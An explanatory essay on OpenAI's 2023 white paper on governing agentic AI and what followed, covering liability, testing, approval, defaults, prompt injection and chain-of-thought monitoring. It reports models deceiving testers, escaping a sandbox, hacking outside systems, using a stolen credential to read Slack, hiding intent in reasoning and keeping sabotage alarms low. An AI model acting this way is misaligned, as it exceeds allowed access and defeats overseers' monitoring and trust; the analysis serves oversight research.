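# OpenAI's 2023 white paper and grants on governing AI agents, and what became of them

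## What the paper meant by an agent, and who should answer for its harms

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order, while a person checks on it only now and then. In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and fourteen colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a white paper on how society might govern such systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defined agentic AI, named the parties who might answer for its harms, and proposed precautions for each. OpenAI also opened a small grant program on the same questions.

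OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), the call for grant proposals that opened on 14 December, gives two of the company's own products, GPTs and the Assistants API, as examples of a trend towards systems that act more autonomously. GPTs were custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build, share and equip with tools for browsing and coding. The Assistants API was a programming interface that OpenAI had introduced that November to help outside developers build assistants that automate certain tasks, according to *OpenAI Sets Its Sights on Autonomous Digital Assistants*.

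Neither product had much autonomy, and the white paper was largely about systems that did not exist yet. It acknowledged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In a talk posted the following April, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) described an agent with the goal of optimising its own code. It reasoned that it should create a new agent for the job and gave that agent the same prompt. The new agent did the same, and the task was passed on repeatedly without being done. Shavit concluded that systems of the day were "not particularly good at being agentic". *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also observed that agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks.

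### Agenticness as a matter of degree

Shavit and colleagues defined agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...", rather than trying to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Agenticness has four components.

Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can reach, including any targets for reliability, speed and safety. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law ranks above one that can only sort those questions into two categories. Environmental complexity concerns how many domains and parties are involved in the settings where the system can succeed, how long the work lasts and how many outside tools it takes. A system that is expert at every board game ranks above one that is expert only at chess. Adaptability is how well the system can cope with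 the unexpected. A human customer-service representative who can handle an unprecedented request is more adaptable than a rule-based system that cannot. Independent execution is how far the system can reach its goals reliably without a human stepping in. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain conditions, has more independent execution than a car that needs a driver throughout.

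The paper uses a scale because its authors saw no clear line between GPT-4 and an "agent". They also expected progress along all four dimensions, which would soon have made any threshold look arbitrary. A scale also suits their view of risk. Shavit told his audience that the problems grow roughly in proportion to how agentic a system is. But the scale has no units, so a court or regulator can't use the definition to determine when a duty begins.

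The white paper also defines agency more broadly than other scholars do. Its example of a system with a complex goal is one that answers questions. Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they tie it to acting directly in the world over long periods, so a system that mainly makes predictions ranks low.

Shavit and colleagues had in mind systems that pursue goals people give them. Calling a system agentic does not imply that it is conscious, deserves moral concern, or has motives of its own. This matters for accountability because a machine with a will of its own would start to seem blameworthy. Desai and Riedl (2026) quote the distinction in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, where they make a similar warning that if the law came to treat software as a person, companies could use it to avoid responsibility.

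Being agentic is also different from being general or performing tasks well. A model can get better at legal questions and still do nothing until someone asks, though *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that gains in skill or breadth can "unlock" the ability to act as an agent. A system doesn't need a physical body to be agentic, and many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

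### Three parties and a plane ticket

The model developer trains the AI model underlying an agent, which broadly determines what the agent can do. The system deployer builds and runs the system around the model, which includes writing the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), connecting the tools and supplying the interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it a goal.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the roles with a scheduling assistant built on the Assistants API. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It also runs the model and connects it to tools, while an outside company designs the app, chooses the system prompt and supplies an email template for the invitations, so the two companies share the deployer's role. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. If the outside company trains GPT-4 further on its own data, it may also take on some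 of the developer's responsibilities. The example also involves a compute provider, which operates the chips, and third parties such as the people who receive the invitations.

These labels do not determine who is responsible for a harm. The doctor may bear more of the responsibility when using a diagnostic agent in a hospital, while the maker may bear more for a consumer app marketed as a personal diagnostic tool. The authors left open how companies that share a role should divide its duties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, think developers and deployers can mostly work that out between themselves, by contract beforehand or in a settlement afterwards.

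Suppose a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have built a more reliable model that was less likely to mistake the goal. The deployer could have blocked any purchase without explicit approval. The user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system known to make mistakes. Even the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Shavit retold the story with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket, and warned that when everybody could have acted differently, maybe "nobody in particular feels like it was on them".

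### The argument for a shared baseline

From cases like this one Shavit and colleagues build an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Several parties could have prevented a typical harm from an agent.
2. Each can therefore blame the others, and the blame may land on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it.
3. Accountability should give people reasons to make harms rarer and milder, as efficiently as possible.
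4. So at least one person, company or other legal entity should answer for every direct harm that goes uncompensated. The AI system alone does not count.
5. To identify that party, society needs baseline best practices that it expects prudent developers, deployers and users to follow. After a harm, one can then ask who departed from them in a way that failed to prevent it.

The baseline is meant to precede the law. It could inform regulation, contracts, insurance and the standard of care that courts apply in negligence cases.

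In an experiment relevant to the worry about misplaced blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in scenarios such as a kidnapping scam with a cloned voice, or an AI system that deletes business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a check on their reading, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the new division, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

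In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of that is arithmetic, because everyone's percentage grows when one party is removed. Allowing for this leaves 26 of 95 responses, or 27%, which is the safer figure. The participants were online and read only short descriptions, so a jury might judge differently, but the result is what one would fear if nobody had agreed beforehand on what each party owed. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), however, participants still held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a leading cause.

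In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline later suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the idea, as Desai and Riedl recount. Shavit cited the case as support for human accountability. It does support that, but it was an easy case because the tribunal did not have to divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) still finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says courts will probably treat an agent as its deployer's instrument.

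The white paper's argument also has a gap, because it aims for somebody to answer for every uncompensated direct harm but uses a test based on fault. If every party follows the baseline and the agent buys the ticket anyway, nobody is at fault under that test. Closing the gap would take something like strict liability, which makes a producer pay without proof of carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, and no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI.

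### Can accountability work on agents?

Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when one person delegates work to another who knows more and may want something different. Their remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues that all three may fail when the delegate is an AI.

Bonuses and penalties work on people because people want money and freedom. An AI agent by default has neither motive, and programming it to value its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, which bonuses cannot fix. Monitoring is difficult when the agent works at superhuman speed and scale, and it is somewhat circular to ask people to check a system designed to outperform them. A second AI could do the checking, but it is open to the same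 faults. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software, and shutting an agent down may be disruptive when a lot depends on it.

Much of this doesn't apply to the white paper, because its incentives fall on companies and people, who do care about money. Kolt cites the paper's principle that some human entity must be accountable, and favours liability for developers, deployers and users. He would divide that liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also borrows a rule from American agency law, close to a baseline of good practice, under which a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

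Desai and Riedl reply that engineers can restrict software, so they need not try to motivate it. Programs interact through APIs, defined interfaces that limit what one program can request from another, and online commerce already relies on them to control transactions at a distance. On this view, the airline in the cheesecake story has one of the better means of stopping the agent. The argument is weaker for agents such as Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which, as Kolt describes it, types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person does.

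Part of the critique holds up: agents are hard to supervise, and their actions are hard to foresee. Few users can supervise an agent that acts faster than they can read, so under a baseline that requires them to, they would be blamed for failing at something few can do. Agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit is appropriate for systems whose behaviour is so unpredictable. If liability depends on control, an operator can also escape it by controlling the agent less. These problems are a reason not to rely heavily on users and to put the main duties on developers and deployers, who can act before the agent starts.

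### Seven practices and four wider effects

Shavit explained that the authors arrived at their seven practices by imagining an agent going wrong and then asking what anyone could reasonably have done to prevent it.

- Evaluate whether the agent is suitable for the task before relying on it.
- Limit the actions it can take, and require human approval for the gravest.
- Set cautious default behaviour, such as assuming that users would rather keep their money.
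- Make the agent's reasoning and actions legible to the user.
- Have a second AI system monitor the agent automatically.
- Make the agent's actions attributable to someone who can answer for them.
- Keep the agent interruptible, so that people can always stop it safely.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that the seven practices, even together, do not fully address the risks of present systems, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced ones. None of the practices covers securing agents against attackers who hijack them. The paper also declined to recommend methods for training a model to follow its user's goals, because the field was moving too quickly. Shavit and colleagues argued that someone must answer for each harm, but they had no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability and left open who should bear the liability.

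Some effects arise from many agents in use at once, and precautions by individual parties may not reach them. The authors described four.

In an adoption race, firms deploy agents they have not properly vetted because they fear that competitors have already deployed theirs. The paper's example was code-writing agents that work fast but sometimes leave serious security flaws. Desai and Riedl cite a figure from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which by May 2026 attributed more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase to its Claude models.

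Agents may displace workers by expanding the range of tasks routine enough to automate, although this could also make many workers more productive.

The balance between attack and defence could shift if agents automate one side's work faster than the other's, for example if defenders still rely on human monitoring against a flood of automated cyberattacks. Attacks by agents are no longer hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues report that in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems.

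Correlated failures happen when agents built on similar models and data all fail in the same way. For example, a lender may have enough staff to cover for a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time, but would come to a halt if every copy failed at once.

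## Testing, limits, approval and default behaviour

Three of the seven practices apply before an agent acts: testing whether it suits the task, limiting what it may do without permission, and giving it sensible defaults for whatever the user didn't specify. Much of this was speculation in 2023, but OpenAI has now sold agents for almost two years, and researchers have begun to study how people supervise them.

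### Is the agent suitable for the task?

Shavit and colleagues say that before relying on an agent, the deployer or the user should assess whether it can do the job across the conditions it is likely to meet. Reliability matters less when little is at stake, provided the interface doesn't lead users to expect it.

An agent's task is a chain of actions, so even rare errors compound. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" makes this point without numbers. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task still succeeds only about 37% of the time. An agent whose tasks become ten times longer therefore needs roughly a tenth of the error rate per step to stay as reliable.

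Real agents depart from the formula. Some detect a failed step and retry it, which improves their chance of success. Errors can also cluster, as when an agent misreads the goal and gets every later step wrong. More runs then finish without errors than the formula predicts, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors.

One remedy is to test each subtask on its own. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that used GPT-4 to build an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud service, and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. If there are too many subtasks to test them all, a deployer could start with the riskiest, such as financial transactions.

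An agent that does well on every subtask may still fail to combine them properly. For example, it may gather the right figures and then run the wrong calculation on them. Testing to a high standard also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a subtask fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, and those trials cover only the conditions the tester thought of. The white paper points out that unforeseen conditions have also slowed progress on self-driving cars. According to the white paper, there are few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, but it leaves open how much testing is "sufficient". That is the hardest question here, because a court can't fault a deployer for testing too little until someone has defined how much is enough.

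Some developers partly avoid this problem by keeping the chain of steps short. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Participants described splitting large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. This works, but the agent loses some of the independence that makes it useful.

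### How OpenAI tests its agents now

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three approaches. Fixed tests measure known risks. Monitoring shows how a model behaves during training and use. In adversarial audits, testers stress the model to find failures that the fixed tests miss. These approaches mainly measure alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. The deployer or the customer still has to find out whether an agent can reliably do a particular customer's bookkeeping.

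According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. For the earlier stage of training, OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It describes a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as an eventual aspiration.

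Shavit and colleagues also wanted developers to test how much harm a model could enable. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-release tests missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw the failures during limited internal use, and the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved the model's training, added monitoring and then restored limited access. To check the new safeguards, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more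 of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was small and OpenAI assessed the results itself, but the episode supports the 2023 white paper's suspicion that some failures only appear in something close to real use.

Testing stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond what it had been asked to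 do without checking back.

This is a very clear case of a developer testing an agent, disliking the result and holding it back. But OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. A baseline for other companies would need a standard that doesn't depend on one firm's judgement.

### Limits and approval

Some decisions may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction, which a user should have to approve first. They would forbid other actions entirely, perhaps including control of weapons. They also suggest time-outs, so that an agent left running stops until a human reviews its work and authorises it to continue. The developer can build such limits into the model, the deployer can hard-code them, and users can set their own.

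OpenAI has since released a series of agents and models to run them, among them:

- January 2025: Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf.
- February 2025: deep research, which searches the web and writes a report.
- May 2025: Codex, a coding agent that works in an isolated cloud environment.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent, which combines the abilities of Operator and deep research and can also run commands.
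- October 2025: Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called state of the art at computer use and browsing, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna.
- November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page presents as an advance in cybersecurity agents.

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report a product's risks and safeguards, with its major releases. The Operator card describes three of the white paper's ideas in use. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it completed a purchase or sent an email, and to refuse certain tasks, such as banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. Training an agent to ask for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than blocking it from acting without approval. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have and went ahead without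 approval in the other 8%.

The card for ChatGPT agent, six months later, kept much the same rules. The agent was to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, work under supervision on some sensitive tasks and refuse bank transfers. But it could now also run commands and use connected accounts. Codex launched with stricter limits and had no internet access while it worked, but within weeks OpenAI let users turn access on. The company set some firmer limits for Atlas, whose agent could not install browser extensions or download files.

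*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* anticipated a weakness in hard limits. An agent barred from taking an action can email a person and persuade them to take it, because sending email is allowed. Approving actions one at a time can also fail. OpenAI found that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result nobody would have approved.

For agents with cybersecurity skills, Shavit and colleagues suggested sandboxes, but they doubted that existing ones could contain highly capable systems. They also asked how to test a sandbox without risking the agent's escape. In 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek. The question of how to test sandboxes safely still has no satisfactory answer. OpenAI paused frontier training that August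 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's plans, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, include better security for its research environments.

### Does approval become a rubber stamp?

Shavit and colleagues worried that a user who must approve many actions will consider each one less carefully, until approval becomes a "rubber stamp". They wondered whether minimum review times would help. A user may also lack the context to understand what they are approving. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although both concern programmers reviewing code, which is harder to judge than a shopping order.

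In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers who used agents at least weekly. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, reviewing the result and, rarely, watching it work. Some kept lists of things the agent must never do, and others left the default settings alone. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

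Developers found review tiring, as the agent's code was harder for them to understand than their own and they felt they had to reread all of it after every fix. So they took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assuming that the agent had done what its plan described. These are self-reports, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. But human oversight is probably worse in general than in this sample, since few users understand an agent's work as well as these developers did.

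In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a passed test is misleading. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Participants recalled accepting plausible output without much thought, and several noticed they had done so only when something went visibly wrong. One noticed after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing to the problem, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, they could read, test or edit it, or question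 the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases participants did some checking beyond what the task required, so "rubber stamp" is not quite the right description. But they often ran the wrong checks. One program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

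This makes minimum review times look less promising. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but finding and fixing a fault itself takes time, and running the same example for five more minutes would not have helped. Skill seems to matter more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

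A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint. If the pattern holds, approval would become a weaker safeguard as agents improve, because users would go longer between failures that remind them to be careful.

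The 39% should not be treated as a general rate of human oversight, because the tasks were short, little was at stake, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Approval is likely to work better when everything relevant is on the screen, as with the price and destination of a plane ticket. It is weakest when the agent has done something the user could not have done alone, and relying on a confirmation button then mostly shifts blame from the deployer to the user.

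### What an agent does when nobody has told it

Shavit and colleagues write that users don't want to tell their life story to get help baking a cake, so an agent has to fill in the missing details. They suggest that it should lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. Users should often be able to overrule such defaults, but an agent may need to refuse a user who intends harm. The agent should ask when it is unsure what the user wants and the answer might change what it does.

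These defaults conflict. An agent that asks constantly is a nuisance, may collect sensitive information and sends so many requests that people stop reading them, while one that never asks may buy a plane ticket without the user's approval. The paper had no rule for resolving such conflicts. It also warned that understanding users better is not enough, since some AI systems had learned to tell people what they already seemed to believe.

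OpenAI has since written more detailed rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The versions from late 2025 follow the white paper's advice closely in places. The model should keep side effects small, prefer actions that can be reversed, and check with the user before a step that is irreversible or could have serious consequences. It should ask a question when a wrong guess would cause serious problems, and otherwise make a reasonable assumption.

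The rules for longer tasks go beyond the white paper by requiring the model to work within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and the resources it may use. The scope must also include a time or condition at which the model stops unless the user renews its authority. The white paper described the time-out as something a deployer would impose from outside, while these rules also make it part of how the model itself should behave. An agreed scope is better than a general preference for caution because it settles some of the conflicts before work begins.

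It does ask users to specify a lot in advance, which is not easy. Several of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed. One ended up telling the agent to write in Python, even though that seemed obvious. Another left an agent to fill the gaps, and it made an important technical decision in one part of the project, then a conflicting one hours later.

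Getting a model to follow a rule is also harder than writing one. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to retain instructions helped. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to check back, although the white paper had recommended that default almost three years earlier.

### The missing practice: protection against hijacking

All of this assumes that the agent is working for its user. Shavit and colleagues left hijacking out of their seven practices, though they expected it to need new ones. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. They discussed this mainly as a way to defeat a second AI system that might be monitoring the agent.

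Planted instructions became a central problem once agents began to browse. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which parts it should obey. A chatbot that follows planted instructions may give a bad answer. A browsing agent regularly reads pages written by strangers, and it may be logged in to its user's email or shopping accounts. That access makes the agent more useful, but it also gives attackers more to gain.

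OpenAI has responded with several partial defences. The Model Spec gives no authority by default to text from web pages, files and tools. The company also trains models to resist planted instructions, watches for attacks and has its agents ask before consequential actions. Writing about Atlas in December 2025, it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

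The remaining option is to limit the damage. OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it specific instructions, and look carefully at each request for confirmation. The last of these is sensible but relies on the kind of attention that left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed.

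## Seeing, tracing and stopping an agent

The other four practices are for cases where a user has approved a bad action or had no chance to refuse it. Legibility, automatic monitoring, attributability and interruptibility are meant to help people notice what the agent did, find out who is responsible and stop the agent from doing more.

### Showing users what the agent thought and did

Shavit and colleagues argued that users who can follow an agent's reasoning and actions will notice mistakes sooner. This is fairly easy with language models because they can write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they act. If the cheesecake agent had written that it needed to get its user to Japan, a user reading along could have stopped it before it bought the ticket. Shavit and colleagues also wanted deployers to show what an agent receives from tools and other agents, which could reveal an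 outsider trying to manipulate it.

They thought a ledger of the agent's actions might matter even more. It slows the agent down less than approval does, so it can cover many more actions. But the user reads it after the agent acts, so it suits actions that are easy to reverse.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also warned against relying on the chain of thought. Early research had found that models sometimes don't use the reasoning they write down, so reading it could give users a false sense of security. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is no better, because the agent will probably make up a reason. And an agent that writes thousands of words per action soon produces more than anyone can read.

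In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users. In a statement that the software developer Willison quoted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not aligned with its policies. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision to hide it. OpenAI's later reasoning models also show only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text.

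There is a good argument for hiding a model's raw reasoning from users, though. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intent. A company that shows raw reasoning to its customers has a motive to train the model to make it presentable, which could ruin the reasoning as evidence. But if the reasoning is hidden, only the company can check it. The white paper had left open whether deployers should have to show users an agent's "internal monologue", and OpenAI decided not to show it in its own products.

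### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still be misleading. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore separates legibility (whether a human can follow the text) from faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning).

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

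- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers can plant something that sways the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text in order to compute its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

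Overseers mostly want to know whether they can detect misbehaviour from an agent's reasoning, a property researchers call monitorability. Until recently the findings were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Another OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, suggested that models would struggle to disguise their reasoning even if they had a motive to.

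That second finding did not last long. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers paired exam questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. Long reasoning is harder to control, so they compared models at similar lengths. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk before answering correctly.

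The testers had asked Astra to disguise its reasoning, so its ability to do so doesn't show that it would choose to. But Astra also did worse in tests that gave it no reason to hide anything. It often wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, which left less evidence to find. Most of the gap closed when it wrote at length. In some tests, though, a planted influence shifted its answers while its written reasoning made it look as if it had reached them independently. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

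OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent text. If that is right, misbehaviour that takes long planning should still leave traces in what it writes. But fewer and fewer tasks need written reasoning.

Shavit and colleagues had warned that future systems might perform better by reasoning in compressed forms that people can't read. Press reports said that Astra's design allows more reasoning without a chain of thought, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The company says it is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning is not due to a change in architecture, and it is still looking for the cause.

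OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that it behaved better than its predecessor. It promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not specify the limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already pointed out that nobody knew how much monitorability was enough. Outsiders can't easily follow the trend. Davies and Bearman proposed five indicators for developers to publish, and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of them.

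For now, a chain of thought that reveals a bad plan is valuable evidence, but one that reveals none is much weaker evidence that there was no such plan, and it has become weaker with Astra.

### A second AI to watch the first

Since users can't read everything, Shavit and colleagues suggested that a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. The deployer could provide this as a service, or users could set it up themselves.

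"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" identifies three problems with using an AI model to monitor an agent, one of which is cost. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent and reads everything the agent writes, the computing bill may double, and it rises further if the monitor also reasons at length. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss what a larger one is doing, although spotting a mistake can be easier than doing the job properly. Deployers competing on price would be tempted to economise on monitoring.

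Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. The deployer may have to keep records of sensitive sessions, and people may censor themselves if they know that someone may read their work. An authoritarian government could use the same monitoring systems to control people.

Finally, the monitor may fail together with the agent. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text, and then the monitor would not report the attack.

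False alarms are a further problem, which the white paper did not work through. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Over a million actions, the results would be:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

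Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Anyone checking them would go through about 111 false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop paying attention. Catching all 100 harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

Judging by OpenAI's own figures, the volume of alarms is a practical concern. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation, with Astra producing the final turn, and had a monitor grade the results. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks for low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstating success. It flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of those, the user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted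 a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Checking every flag would mean reviewing about one task in seven. OpenAI's working system instead ranks alarms by urgency and pages the security team only for the top rank. This is sensible, but a serious case can be missed if it is ranked too low. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model had some success in keeping the alarms below the top rank. Monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning.

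OpenAI previously monitored employees' coding sessions and many training runs. With Astra, it extended monitoring to all internal use in which the model operates tools, including tests and training, and staff who receive an alert can stop the work. It added similar monitoring to customers' tool-using sessions at launch, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). So at least one deployer has accepted an expense that, according to the white paper, competition might discourage. This wider coverage also increases the privacy concern, because the monitor reads customers' inputs as well as the agent's reasoning and actions.

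A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Davies and Bearman call this arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents, but it wasn't running at the time.

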